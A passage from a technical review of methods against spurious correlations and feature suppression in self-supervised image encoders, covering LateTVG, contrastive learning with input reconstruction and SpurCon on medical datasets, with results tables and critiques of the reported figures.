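On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this sampling improved SimCLR, Barlow Twins, SimSiam and DINO by 1.0 to 3.9 points at every correlation strength, but it recovered little of the accuracy lost to the correlation. At the strongest correlation, 99.5%, the data contain few exceptions to sample, and SimCLR's accuracy rose only from 23.0% to 24.2%. Zhu and colleagues report that the sampling still beat JTT, a supervised method that repeats the images a first model misclassified. However, their JTT figures seem to be in reverse order, and if so, JTT is slightly ahead at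 99.5%.

With the method, the probe recognised 38.9% of blond men in CelebA, up from 37.2%. Balancing the probe's labels would probably achieve a far larger gain. The method also improved hair classification for men with MAE, where similarity is measured between two differently masked copies of an image.

An image may be slow to learn because it contains content the encoder has neglected, but it may also be hard to match because it is blurred or its two crops show different objects. Sampling blurred or mismatched images more often would not help the encoder learn the neglected content.

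In a related method, LateTVG, Hamidieh and colleagues pass one view through the encoder and the other through a copy with the smallest weights of its last layers set to zero. Training then pulls the two outputs together. Earlier studies of supervised networks had found that such pruning hurts performance most on rare examples. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore expect the two outputs to differ more for rare examples, which would give these examples more influence on the loss. They do not test this explanation directly.

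The table gives SimSiam's worst-group accuracy in per cent. As before, the probe used balanced labels.

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best pruning setting | LateTVG, average of five best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| ColoredMNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

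The last column is more reliable. For MetaShift, the paper lists a best worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average accuracy of 70.1%, but a model's average accuracy can't be lower than its worst-group accuracy. The ColoredMNIST figures have the same problem, so the figures in each pair must come from different models or contain errors. Even by the more cautious measure, LateTVG helped on four of the five datasets. On Waterbirds, its performance remained close to chance.

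On Hard ImageNet, stronger pruning lowered the classifier's accuracy on images whose object was covered, which Hamidieh and colleagues interpret as less reliance on the surroundings. The strongest pruning lowered it by 11.1 points, but accuracy on the intact images fell by just as much, so the encoder may simply have become worse. The mildest pruning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on intact images and 2.4 on covered ones.

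### Adding a prediction of the input

A contrastive encoder can leave out an object that it doesn't need for matching, but a decoder cannot redraw that object from a representation that omits it. Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2023), therefore add a reconstruction task to contrastive learning. The same encoder receives both the usual pair of views and a version of the image with some patches hidden. The total loss is

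$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda\,\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed image and $\lambda=10$. Training with the reconstruction task alone comes first, because this worked better than starting with both.

The method is motivated by a theorem about representations of different sizes. An encoder with few outputs must lose information. Adding outputs that are always zero to the best such encoder leaves its contrastive loss unchanged. By the theorem, under a mild condition, the enlarged encoder is at a local minimum or a saddle point of the loss, which is a point where the slope is zero but some direction leads downhill. The best possible loss hardly changes beyond about 200 outputs, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to use the new ones.

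The theorem does not show that training stops there, since gradient descent can leave a saddle point. But its practical prediction held in one test, where increasing SimCLR's outputs from 512 to 1,024 left digit accuracy at 16% on images of digits in front of photographed objects.

The method's contrastive part follows MoCo, so MoCo is the natural comparison. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on frozen encoders.

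| Task | MoCo | MoCo with input prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on photographed objects: digit | 15.7 | 88.3 |
| Digits on photographed objects: object | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Faces: gender | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Faces: age group | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| Faces: ethnicity | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| ImageNet, all augmentations | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, no colour distortion | 60.4 | 65.9 |

Robinson and colleagues had objected that an earlier hybrid, by several of the same researchers, harmed some features to avoid suppressing others. The objection holds in these results, but the harm is small. The two attributes that MoCo already represented well lost 0.7 and 2.0 points, while the neglected ones gained between 5.5 and 72.6. The hybrid also made ImageNet accuracy less dependent on colour distortion, although removing the distortion still lowered accuracy by 5 points.

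The advantage mostly disappeared when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder with labels. Digit accuracy was 92.7% for MoCo and 93.3% for the hybrid. The method is therefore most useful when the encoder stays frozen.

Like staged learning, the hybrid preserves the nuisance factor as well as the content, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the preserved information may be irrelevant. Their tests show that more attributes become readable, but not whether accuracy holds when the background no longer predicts the class. The decoder adds computation only during training, but Zhang and colleagues consider even that impractical for models as large as CLIP.

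### Using labels for the nuisance factor

In medical imaging, experts can often name a nuisance factor. Patients with a collapsed lung frequently have a chest tube, and dermatologists sometimes photograph a suspicious mole next to a ruler. Labelling the factor in every image would take too long, so in *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask an expert for ten examples of each combination of diagnosis and nuisance value, or 40 images in all. They average the representations for each nuisance value, then assign every other image the value whose average is nearer.

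They then train a small network on top of a frozen image encoder, using a supervised contrastive loss in which all images with the same diagnosis are positives for one another. A positive pair has weight 4 if the images come from the same patient but differ in the nuisance factor, 2 if they come from the same patient and share the nuisance value, and 1 if they come from different patients. The largest weight pulls together pairs such as two scans of one patient's collapsed lung, with and without the tube.

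The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CheXpert contains chest X-rays and ISIC 2020 contains photographs of skin lesions. The reweighted classifier uses the same frozen encoder and estimated nuisance labels, but simply gives rare groups more weight. For Waterbirds, the bird's species takes the place of the patient.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
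| Reweighted classifier | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| Weighted contrastive loss | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

On the medical datasets, most of the improvement comes from reweighting. The contrastive loss adds 2.0 points on CheXpert and 6.4 on ISIC 2020. The smallest test group in ISIC 2020 has 27 images, so if that is the worst group, 6.4 points correspond to fewer than two images.

Average accuracy on ISIC 2020 fell from 98.2% with the ordinary classifier to 80.3% with the contrastive method. The first figure is misleading because about 98.2% of the test images are benign, so labelling every image benign would score the same. It is better to compare how the methods rank images. The ordinary classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one 86.3% of the time, and the contrastive method does so 84.8% of the time. The contrastive method therefore did not separate the two diagnoses better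 overall, and much of its worst-group gain over the ordinary classifier probably comes from labelling images malignant more readily.

The method trains in about eight minutes on one graphics card. It tolerates some expert errors, but when a fifth of the expert's labels were wrong, its advantage over reweighting on ISIC 2020 shrank to 0.3 points.

### The price of invariance

An encoder that ignores colour cannot support a task that depends on it. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes, colour distortion removed almost all the information about background hue. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xiao and others also found that some augmentations destroy information about a feature and so make it harder for the encoder to learn. Li and colleagues make the same argument about backgrounds, because removing them would help to classify digits but make it impossible to classify the objects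 behind the digits.

A developer who expects to need colour information can leave out colour distortion with little loss of accuracy if they have as much data as DINOv2 used. With a small dataset and a SimCLR-style method, leaving it out could lower accuracy by 20 points or more.

Methods that train without nuisance labels may still need them for tuning. Hamidieh and colleagues note that all the supervised remedies they reviewed use group labels to select a model. Their own method has a similar difficulty, since without group labels one cannot tell which pruning setting gives the best worst-group accuracy. On MetaShift, the best setting scored 19 points above the average of the top five.

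| Remedy | What the developer must know | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | That colour is irrelevant | Adds 22 points to SimCLR on ImageNet, but only about 1 to DINOv2 with 142 million images | Loses colour information |
| Repainted backgrounds | Object classes, relevant backgrounds and group labels | Best worst-group result on MetaShift; tied with simpler methods on Waterbirds and NICO++ | Four generated images per photograph |
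| Lower temperature or harder negatives | Nothing about the nuisance | Better shape and texture on Trifeature | Worse colour |
| Implicit feature modification | Nothing about the nuisance | Better on all Trifeature attributes in the original tests; no average gain in a later comparison | Almost no computation, but can weaken other features |
| Staged learning | Nothing about the nuisance | Average probe accuracy up from 83% to 93% | Several encoders and three times the training; keeps the nuisance |
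| Learning-speed-aware sampling | Nothing about the nuisance | Gains of 1.0 to 3.9 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Similarity tracking for every image; little help when exceptions are rare |
| LateTVG | Nothing in training; group labels to find the best setting | Better worst-group accuracy on four of five datasets | Strong pruning lowers ordinary accuracy |
| Contrastive loss with input prediction | Nothing about the nuisance | Digit accuracy up from 16% to 88% on a frozen encoder | An extra decoder in training; small losses on dominant features; keeps the nuisance |
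| Weighted supervised contrastive loss | Diagnoses, patient identities and about 40 nuisance labels | 2.0 and 6.4 points above reweighting on two medical datasets | Expert time; uncertain gain where test groups are small |
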